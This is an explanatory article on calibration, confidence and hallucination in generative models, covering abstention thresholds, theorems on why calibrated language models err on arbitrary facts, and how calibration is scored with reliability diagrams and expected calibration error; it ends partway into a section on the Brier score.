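# Calibration and uncertainty estimation for generative models in high-stakes use

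## Errors, confidence and calibration in generative models

A generative model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from examples and produces new examples of the same kind, such as text, images, molecular structures or weather forecasts. The best known are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their output is usually fluent even when it is wrong, so a reader who does not already know the answer often cannot tell whether it is right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" None replied "I don't know", and all three gave wrong answers: a term from statistics, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme.

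A wrong drug dose can kill, whereas a wrong acronym does little harm. When errors can be that serious, people want a model not only to give good answers but also to warn them when an answer is doubtful. They also want some idea of how often it will give a wrong answer without a warning.

### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding step then picks a token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the answer. This repeats until the answer is complete. When the choice is random, the same question can produce different answers.

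The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

Here $a_1$ is the first token of the answer, $a_2$ is the second, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Each factor depends on the question and on all the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

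*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a weighting of strings by their probability of occurring in a language. The probability a model assigns to an answer is therefore not the chance that the answer is true. A popular misconception can receive a much higher probability than a true sentence about an obscure enzyme.

Wording and length also affect an answer's probability, which makes it a less reliable measure of confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may output "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These strings share the probability of the same answer, so each can have a modest probability even if nearly all of the total lies on Paris. Length matters because a string's probability is the product of its token probabilities.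 Each extra token multiplies that product by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to have low probabilities even when they are true. Taking the $n$-th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens, corrects for length but not for wording. Adding up the probabilities of all the correct wordings is impractical because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length.

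*Are language models rational?* (2024) considers measuring a model's degree of belief in a claim by asking whether the claim is the case and taking the probability that the next token is "yes", instead of scoring a sentence that states the claim. This still underestimates the degree of belief, because the model can assent in many other words.

Other generators work differently inside, but training still fits a probability distribution to examples, and each output is a draw from that distribution. An image generator can produce a hand with six fingers, and a molecule generator can produce a compound that no chemist can make. Weather generators differ slightly in that forecasters usually consider many draws together. If it rains in a town in 30 of 100 simulations, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain there.

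### Correctness, confidence and two kinds of doubt

An output is correct or wrong only by a stated criterion, such as matching a reference answer for a short factual question or passing a set of tests for computer code. For an assistant that answers hospitals' questions about drug doses, a reasonable criterion would be that the dose and the interval both match the hospitals' own drug guide for the patient's weight and kidney function. A criterion that ignored the interval would lower the assistant's error rate without changing any of its answers. Any statement about errors should therefore identify the grader, meaning the person or program that applies the criterion.

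Hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as true, is one kind of error. The assistant hallucinates if it invents a maximum dose. If it gives the right dose but omits a dangerous interaction, it also makes an error under a criterion that asks for interactions, even though nothing in the answer is false.

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that an answer is correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish it from uncertainty, which describes how widely belief spreads over all the possible answers. Free text doesn't come with a confidence value, so one must be derived from token probabilities, from repeated sampling, or by prompting the model for a percentage. These methods can give different results. For example, Hu and colleagues describe models that are told a coin lands heads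 with probability 0.7. The models correctly state 0.7 when asked, but the token probabilities that govern their simulated tosses do not match it.

Low confidence can have two different causes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and requested an answer only if the model knew it. Three attempts produced three different dates, none of them in autumn, when the birthday falls. This is knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, because a birth certificate would remove it. Uncertainty about the next roll of a fair die is irreducible, or aleatoric, because a prediction of "four" deserves confidence 1/6 however much anyone learns about dice. The term also covers questions with several right answers, such as a request for the opening line of a story.

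Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, recommend looking up information or training further when a model's uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and declining to answer when the uncertainty is irreducible. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, consider this distinction too crude to locate where uncertainty arises, and trace variation in output to the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding step.

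### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with frequency. Of the answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer, and it depends on which questions are in the set. An assistant could be well calibrated on adult doses and badly overconfident on doses for newborns, yet look acceptably calibrated when the two are measured together.

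Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. But, as *CALIBER* (2026) notes, such a model gives no information about which answers are likely to be wrong. It lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Conversely, a model that assigns 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but anyone who takes the 0.98 at face value will be badly misled. Researchers therefore score the two properties with different formulas.

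Developers rarely report either score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no measurement of calibration. They describe the review as illustrative and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

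The literature uses "calibrated" for two properties, and arguments go wrong when one slides into the other. The definition above concerns confidence and accuracy. In the theory of pretraining, the stage that fits a model to a large body of text, the word means instead that the model's output distribution matches the distribution of its training text in some respect. Kalai and colleagues use a version with a single number. Let $T$ be the set of texts to which the model assigns more than a certain probability, $\hat p(T)$ the share of the model's own output that falls in this set, and $p(T)$ the share of the training distribution that falls in it. Miscalibration is then

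$$\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$$

The requirement does not involve stated confidence or graded answers. It is also weak, because a model that gives every text the same probability has $\delta = 0$ even though it reflects no knowledge of the language.

A model's output can match the statistics of its training text whether or not its stated confidence is calibrated. Suppose the training text omits many people's birthdays, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of them. Across these people, the model produces each date about as often as the text would, so it is calibrated to its training text, but a date drawn this way is wrong 364 times in 365. If the system reports a confidence of 1/365, that confidence is calibrated too, and a user can discard the answer. If it reports 0.9, the output still matches the training text equally well, but the confidence is useless.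 In the limiting case given by Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence hallucinates every time with a calibration error of zero.

Their paper also argues that a model which has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This makes sense if calibration means matching the training text, but would be absurd if it referred to confidence. The same is true of an earlier theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in "Calibrated language models must hallucinate". *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites that theorem but, in the next sentence, defines calibration in the other sense, describing a well-calibrated model as one whose confidence matches the probability of being right.

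Calibrated next-token probabilities and calibrated confidence in answers are easy to confuse because they go together in some settings. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is also the model's confidence that B is right. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on such questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern for free text by sampling many answers per question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the confidence. By this measure, models were well calibrated after pretraining as long as they answered directly, but instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration. Their explanation is part proof and part conjecture, so the link between the two properties is an empirical regularity with some theoretical support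 and does not follow from the definitions.

### When to answer

A system abstains when it declines to answer, for example by outputting "I don't know" or passing the case to a person. The answer rate is the share of questions it answers. The residual error rate is the share of all cases in which a wrong output reaches the user after abstention and any further checks. For the dosing assistant, a residual error rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 wrong doses a year.

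Every question ends in a correct answer, an error or an abstention, so the three shares add up to 1, and a comparison that looks at only one of them can mislead. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues measured two OpenAI models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Answer rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 79% |
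| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 57% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it would also give wrong answers to 77% of questions, compared with 21% for GPT-5-mini, and a user with no other way to check them would receive those errors.

How readily a system should abstain depends on the cost of an error. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. If the probability of being correct is $p$, answering has the expected score

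$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-L) = p(1+L) - L$$

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The confidence threshold $t$ is 0.5 when $L = 1$, 0.9 when $L = 9$, and 0.999 when $L = 999$.

The underlying rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who showed in 1970 that a pattern-recognition system achieves the best trade-off between errors and rejections by rejecting a case if the probability of the most likely class falls below a fixed threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule with a penalty of $c$ for rejecting and 1 for an error, so the system answers if the probability exceeds $1 - c$. Setting $c = 1/(1+L)$ gives the formula above. The rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so at a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

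Chow's proof assumes that the system has the true probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that with estimated probabilities a single threshold is no longer optimal, and they propose one for each class. On images of English farmland, a separate threshold for each type of land cover gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold. However, they tuned the thresholds on the test images, which favors the method with more thresholds. A hospital might need a stricter threshold for chemotherapy than for antibiotics if the assistant's confidence is too high on chemotherapy.

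Errors in estimated confidence do more harm when the stakes are high. With a penalty of $L = 999$ for a wrong answer, an answer with a stated confidence of 0.9995 passes the threshold. If its true chance of being correct is 0.99, the expected score is $0.99 - 0.01 \times 999 = -9$, far worse than not answering.

### Which answers to trust, and how many errors remain

Suppose the dosing assistant would be right 99% of the time if it never abstained. It would then give 10,000 wrong doses a year, and the hospitals would have to stop 99% of those to get down to 100. If the assistant reported a confidence of 0.99 for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but this wouldn't help the hospitals catch errors, because any threshold would either release every answer or withhold every answer. To know which answers to trust, the hospitals need confidence scores that are calibrated and also discriminate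 between right and wrong answers.

Suppose now that the assistant's confidence varies between answers, is perfectly calibrated, and exceeds 0.999 on 800,000 of the million questions. The assistant answers those and sends the other 200,000 to a pharmacist. The expected number of wrong doses from the assistant is the sum of $1 - p$ over the answers it gives. This is 640 if its confidence on those answers averages 0.9992, and 80 if it averages 0.9999. Both systems use the same threshold, but only the second meets a target of 100. The threshold determines whether each answer is worth giving, but it does not determine the total number of errors. Even a good estimate of that total is of little use to a nurse checking one particular dose.

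Both totals also depend on the confidence being exactly right above 0.999, where errors are so rare that a test finds few. Among 1,000 released answers, the worse system would make 0.8 errors on average and the better one 0.1, so a reviewer who checked all 1,000 could easily find no errors and still not know which system the hospitals had bought.

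## Theoretical limits on eliminating errors

Better data and better models remove many errors. Several theorems suggest that some errors would remain even if the training text contained no mistakes. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the text, the model and the questions, and a real system may not meet them. Researchers and journalists have nonetheless cited such results as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

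### Facts that follow no pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) calls a fact arbitrary if nothing else in the training text indicates whether it is true. The paper's example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. By contrast, a model that has learned arithmetic can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 even if the training text never says so. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes sentences like the one about Wilkins on its own will produce mostly false ones.

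In one idealized case, the training text consists of $n$ documents drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Each document contains at most one fact, every fact is true, and the model writes without a prompt. Bad data cannot explain any errors that remain under these conditions.

The argument turns on the missing mass, which is the probability that one more document from the same source would state a fact that the training text lacks. Nobody can observe it directly. The Good–Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates it by the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. To see why this works, take a fact that appears in any given document with probability $\pi$. All $n$ documents miss it with probability $(1-\pi)^n$, and exactly one contains it with probability $n\pi(1-\pi)^{n-1}$. Summing over all facts gives

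$$\text{expected missing mass} = \sum \pi(1-\pi)^n, \qquad \text{expected share seen once} = \sum \pi(1-\pi)^{n-1}$$

These sums differ by at most $1/n$. If 500 of 1,000 lunch reports describe a lunch that appears in no other report, about half of further reports will describe lunches new to the model.

A model that is calibrated to this text will also devote about half of its own output to unseen lunches. It has no way to tell which of them took place, and false lunches vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that output is false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99% over the draw of the training text,

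$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m_1 - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $m_1$ is the share of documents whose fact appears once, $|F|$ is the number of true statements, and $|H|$ is the number of plausible false ones. Mis is a measure of miscalibration between 0 and 1. It is computed by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then comparing the model's probability for each statement with the average probability that the source distribution gives to the statements in its group.

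The theorem assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and that, after training, every unseen statement looks equally likely. People with regular habits violate the second assumption. If Alexa Wilkins eats the same sandwich every day, a model can learn the pattern and make fewer errors. A weaker version of the theorem allows some differences between statements, but the minimum error rate it guarantees is lower.

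In general, the bound could not be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model whose error rate is at most $m_1$. The model picks an unseen statement at random with probability $m_1$ and otherwise repeats a fact it has seen. Despite the paper's title, they write that the result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because further training can reduce errors by giving up calibration.

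### From judging text to writing it

Kalai and colleagues extend the analysis to errors of every kind, including misspellings and miscounts. They compare writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Any model that writes can also judge, by accepting a text if it gives that text a high enough probability. If these judgments are often wrong, much of what the model writes must be wrong too. The proof uses the following quantities:

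- $V$ and $E$ are the sets of valid and erroneous texts, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are their sizes. Both sets contain only plausible texts.
- $p$ is the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, so $p(E)=0$. The model's own distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate is $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$.
- $T$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, and $B$ is the set of all other texts. The model accepts the texts in $T$ and rejects those in $B$.
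- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of wrong judgments in an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test texts come from $p$, and the other half are random members of $E$.
- $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$ is the mismatch with the training text defined earlier.

The theorem states that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, a wrong judgment means accepting an erroneous text. The test presents each erroneous text with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model writes each erroneous text in $T$ with probability greater than $1/|E|$. The model therefore writes errors in this region at least twice as often as it misjudges texts there.

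Below the threshold, a wrong judgment means rejecting a valid text. Half of the test texts come from $p$, so $p(B)$ is twice the frequency of these wrong judgments. The model assigns the same region probability $\hat p(B)$, which differs from $p(B)$ by exactly $\delta$. At most $|V|$ texts in the region are valid, each with probability at most $1/|E|$, and the rest of $\hat p(B)$ is error. The model's error rate in $B$ is therefore at least twice the frequency of wrong judgments there, minus $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$. Adding the two regions gives the theorem.

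A similar inequality holds when the model responds to prompts, with $|V|/|E|$ replaced by the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. Suppose the prompts ask for the birthdays of people whom the training text never mentions, and the text always answers birthday questions with a date. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the true date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364.

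In the earlier birthday example, the model that guesses evenly gives each date a probability slightly below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, so half of its classifications are wrong, and $\delta = 0$. The theorem's lower bound on its error rate is 99.5%, and the actual rate is 99.7%. A model that always outputs "I don't know" also rejects every date, but it puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training text, so $\delta = 1$. The bound is then below zero, and the model makes no errors.

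### Why pretraining keeps the mismatch small

Pretraining usually minimizes cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over texts $x$ from the training distribution. This loss is low when the model gives high probability to the text that people actually wrote. Kalai and colleagues show that a model with a large $\delta$ could easily reduce it. Multiply the probability of every text in $T$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss becomes

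$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(T)\log s + \log\big(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)\big)$$

The derivative of the loss at $s=1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, which has magnitude $\delta$. If 60% of the training distribution falls in $T$ but the model assigns it only 50% probability, the derivative is $-0.1$. Increasing $s$ slightly would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training finds it. It also concerns the loss over the whole distribution, whereas training uses a sample. A model that only repeats its training documents makes no errors and fits the sample perfectly, but it gives no probability to the missing mass, so its $\delta$ is about as large as that mass. It would predict new text very badly, which defeats the purpose of pretraining. Post-training optimizes other objectives and can make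 $\delta$ large.

### Birthdays, capitals and invented citations

When a model judges arbitrary facts missing from its training text, such as people's birthdays, half of its judgments are wrong on average, whatever its design. The model's judgments cannot depend on those birthdays, so the birthdays can be treated as if they were picked at random after training ends.

Kalai and colleagues combine this observation with the Good–Turing estimate. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a question which no other example answers. Replies of "I don't know" do not count as answers. With probability at least 99%,

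$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

Suppose the text contains a billion statements about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second and third terms are then 0.0055 and 0.0050, so a model with $\delta = 0$ errs on at least 18.9% of birthday questions. The paper also constructs a model with $\delta = 0$ whose error rate is at most 20%, so the lower bound could not be much higher. The 2024 theorem gives no information here because its third term is $300/364$, or 0.82.

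The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Among 1,000 statements, 200 might each concern a person mentioned once, while the other 800 concern 100 celebrities mentioned eight times each. Two-thirds of the people are then singletons, but the singleton rate is 20%. The theorem assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text, so celebrities also come up more often in questions. The model may well have memorized the singletons' birthdays, but the singleton rate indicates how often questions will concern people whom the text leaves out, and the errors fall on those people.

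Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in the text, but the phrase there reflects gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than the model's. Any date the model gives for a person missing from that text is still a guess.

The theorem does not imply any errors on country capitals, because each capital appears many times in the training text and their singleton rate is therefore about zero. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

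Fabricated references have been a prominent form of hallucination, although by the same reasoning they should be rare, because an article's title usually appears on its authors' web pages, on publication servers and in the references of other articles. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound on errors, but it means that something other than missing facts must be the cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, because a model's parameters have to store many other types of information besides titles. Kalai and colleagues note that a neural network is less reliable for this task than a database of titles built from the same training text.

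Other errors come from a poor model, and a better model can remove them without any new facts. A trigram model, the standard type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same words with "He". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and both prompts are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues report a newer example in their earlier preprint. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although it has only one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

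### Tests on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 movie records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This result is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the share of facts seen once.

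They then trained four small transformer models on invented biographies. For one of these, T5-Small, they used data in which 28% of facts appeared once, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This made the model miscalibrated and cut its hallucination rate by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. They attribute the drop to repetition making the model overconfident about things it has seen, so that it produces fewer unfamiliar statements.

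The timing of the repetition had effects that the theorem does not predict. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also found that the relation between one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination varied too much between models to give stable coefficients. Their results support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence about its size in today's much larger models. Kalai and Vempala were the journal's two reviewers.

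### Statements outside the training text

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, an uncalibrated model might avoid hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026) examine this possibility in *Innovation*, using Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define the innovation rate, $g(U)$, as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training text. Because all the training statements are true, every hallucination counts toward this rate.

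The converse almost holds. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen ones. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. It follows that, for any $\eta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, the hallucination rate $g(H)$ satisfies

$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. If there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's novel output is false.

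The size of the training text does not appear explicitly in this formula. Under the same assumptions, the 2024 bound contains an error term that grows with the number of documents and eventually makes the bound useless, so it left open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava show that it can't while the model keeps innovating, because nearly all of the novel output remains false. More data can still reduce the total number of errors, because fewer facts are missing and a calibrated model should then innovate less.

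The result depends heavily on how the framework treats truth. A statement counts as true only if the source distribution could produce it, and nothing in the training text helps to separate true unseen statements from false ones. These assumptions are reasonable for facts such as a person's birthday or what they ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and correctly answer sums it has never seen.

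Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment that relaxes this assumption. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had people and four language models judge whether the generated texts were reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of texts judged not to be reviews. However, a text can pass as a review without being true, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relation holds for modern language models. They also suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

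### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use computability theory and need no assumption about calibration. Suppose a computer program can list all language models of some type, counting each stage of training as a separate model. List all possible questions as well, and write down every model's answer to every question:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
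|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

We can define the correct answers by reversing the diagonal, as in the last row. Model 0 is then wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on, so no model on the list is right about everything. A program can compute these correct answers by running model $i$ on question $i$ and returning a different answer. If there are enough possible answers, the correct answer to question $i$ can differ from the outputs of all the models from 0 through $i$, which makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

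This argument covers every architecture and training method, but it counts any departure from a single correct output as a hallucination, including failure to complete a task that takes too long. For example, a model whose computing time grows only polynomially with input length cannot list every $n$-letter string from a two-letter alphabet when $n$ is large, because the number of strings grows exponentially. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model avoids hallucination if it never answers. A model can refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one outside its training data, the correct answers can be defined so that its answer is wrong.

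The proof constructs the correct answers specifically so that every model on the list makes errors. It does not show whether anyone would ask the questions those models get wrong, or how often. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, if users ask question $i$ with probability $1/2^i$, for $i = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, the questions after the twentieth have a combined probability of less than one in a million.

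They prove that, with enough training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, provided that the training answers are acceptable and the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions in use. Their proof uses a program that memorizes every training question and its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough data, the program has memorized almost every question likely to arise. The probability that a new question is not among those memorized is again the missing mass, now for questions instead of facts.

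The amount of data needed is enormous because the number of examples in the proof grows with the number of possible strings. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about the structure of language. They use the program to argue that when a real chatbot fails, one should look for the cause in its data or algorithms rather than in the diagonal argument, and they do not offer it as a practical design. This convincingly answers the claim that computability makes hallucination a practical problem, but it gives no reason to expect a low error rate from the data that developers actually have.

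### Validity against breadth

Other researchers have studied what a generator can learn from valid examples alone. According to Das and Srivastava, E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that such examples are not, in general, enough to identify an unknown language. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that a generator can still reach a point after which all its new strings belong to the language.

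A generator can avoid errors by limiting itself to a narrow range of outputs. Suppose the valid numbers are all the multiples of some unknown power of two, and the examples so far are 16, 48 and 80. A generator that produces only multiples of 16 makes no errors, because these are valid whether the rule is multiples of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. But if the rule is multiples of 2, it leaves out seven-eighths of the valid numbers. A generator that produces all multiples of 2 would cover them, but if the rule is multiples of 16, seven-eighths of its output is wrong.

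According to Kalai and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work and a 2025 paper by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues establish that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

The trade-off matters less where breadth has little value. A story generator needs to produce varied plots, but a hospital gains nothing from a dosing assistant that can suggest many different doses for the same patient. Feedback can also help reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite 2018 work by Steve Hanneke and colleagues on a learner that can check whether an output is valid, for instance by asking a person. This learner can minimize hallucinations with a reasonable amount of data, but the method is not computationally efficient.

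### What abstention changes

The main reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable is that a model does not have to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. This is consistent with their theorem because the system does not imitate ordinary text and so has a large $\delta$.

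Abstention removes errors, but it does not supply missing answers. Suppose that 20% of birthday questions concern people about whom the model has no information, and that it knows all the other birthdays. If it can also tell which people it doesn't know, it has these options:

| Response to unknown birthdays | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 80.05% | 19.95% | 0% |
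| Guess half the time | 80.03% | 9.97% | 10% |
| Never guess | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The model can eliminate its errors only by reducing its answer rate to 80%. If it answers everything, nearly 20% of its answers are wrong. The limit therefore applies to accuracy and answer rate together, and doesn't set a minimum for the error rate alone. Refusing to guess lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points here, because a guess is right just once in 365 times.

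The table is based on a model that perfectly separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Kalai and colleagues argue on OpenAI's website that making this distinction can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence each time. A dosing assistant has the harder task because it has substantial knowledge of most drugs and must detect the cases in which that knowledge fails. It will still make errors if it misses some of those cases, and it will withhold correct doses if it is too cautious.

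### What retrieval and tools change

The theorems about missing facts assume that a model's only source of facts is its training text. A system that searches for information when answering a question breaks this assumption. If a public register lists a birthday, the system can find it there even if the training text omits it. The inequality relating writing errors to judging errors still holds, because it applies to any output distribution. But search can make the system's judgments much more accurate, so the inequality may require few writing errors or none.

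Xu and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply when a model receives information about the correct answers from outside its training examples, such as from a database. They leave open how well providing such information works at scale. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it is asked to summarize or translate. A program that can check the output against the document can reject mismatches.

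Retrieval introduces new errors because a register can be incomplete or wrong, a search can return a different person with the same name, and a model can misread the page. The theorems don't give rates for these errors. The dosing assistant can find the standard dose in a drug guide, but it can't find an allergy that nobody recorded. Kalai and colleagues expect accuracy to stay below 100% however well a model searches or reasons, because some real questions can't be answered from the available information. Computation also limits what a system can answer. A system asked to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key can do no better than reply that it doesn't know.

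### What "cannot reach perfection" means

No system can answer every question and always be right, because some questions depend on information it cannot obtain or computations it cannot complete. A pretrained model that closely matches its training text and faces many arbitrary facts will also make errors, because its error rate on those facts must be close to the singleton rate or above it. But none of these theorems shows that a system must give wrong answers if it is free to abstain.

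None of these results gives the error rate of a deployed product either. Suppose a vendor told the hospitals that the singleton rate for drug doses in its training text was 2%. The assistant's error rate on doses could be far below 2%, because doctors ask about drugs in different proportions from those in the training text, post-training may have taught the model to abstain, and the drug guide supplies doses that the training text lacked. It could also be far above 2% if the assistant misreads patients' weights or the guide is outdated. The hospitals would have to measure the rate on the assistant's actual answers.

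## How calibration is scored

To score a system's confidence, a tester needs the confidence the system reported for each answer and the grader's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Suppose the hospitals test an early version of the dosing assistant on 1,000 questions. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for 600 answers, of which 480 (80%) are correct, and 0.6 for the other 400, of which 280 (70%) are correct. Its overall accuracy is 76%.

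### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The dosing assistant's point at (0.9, 0.8) is below the diagonal because the assistant is overconfident there, and its point at (0.6, 0.7) is above the diagonal because the assistant is underconfident.

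Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The assistant's ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.10$.

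If the assistant instead reported 0.76 for every answer, its ECE would be 0 even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) found that many instruction-tuned models come close to this. They put nearly all their probability on one option of a multiple-choice question, so their confidence hardly varies between questions. ECE then mostly reflects overall accuracy, and it can be deceptively low if the models' confidence happens to be close to that accuracy. The paper therefore includes reliability diagrams alongside ECE.

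### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier proposed a different score for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the verdict $y_i$, so lower is better:

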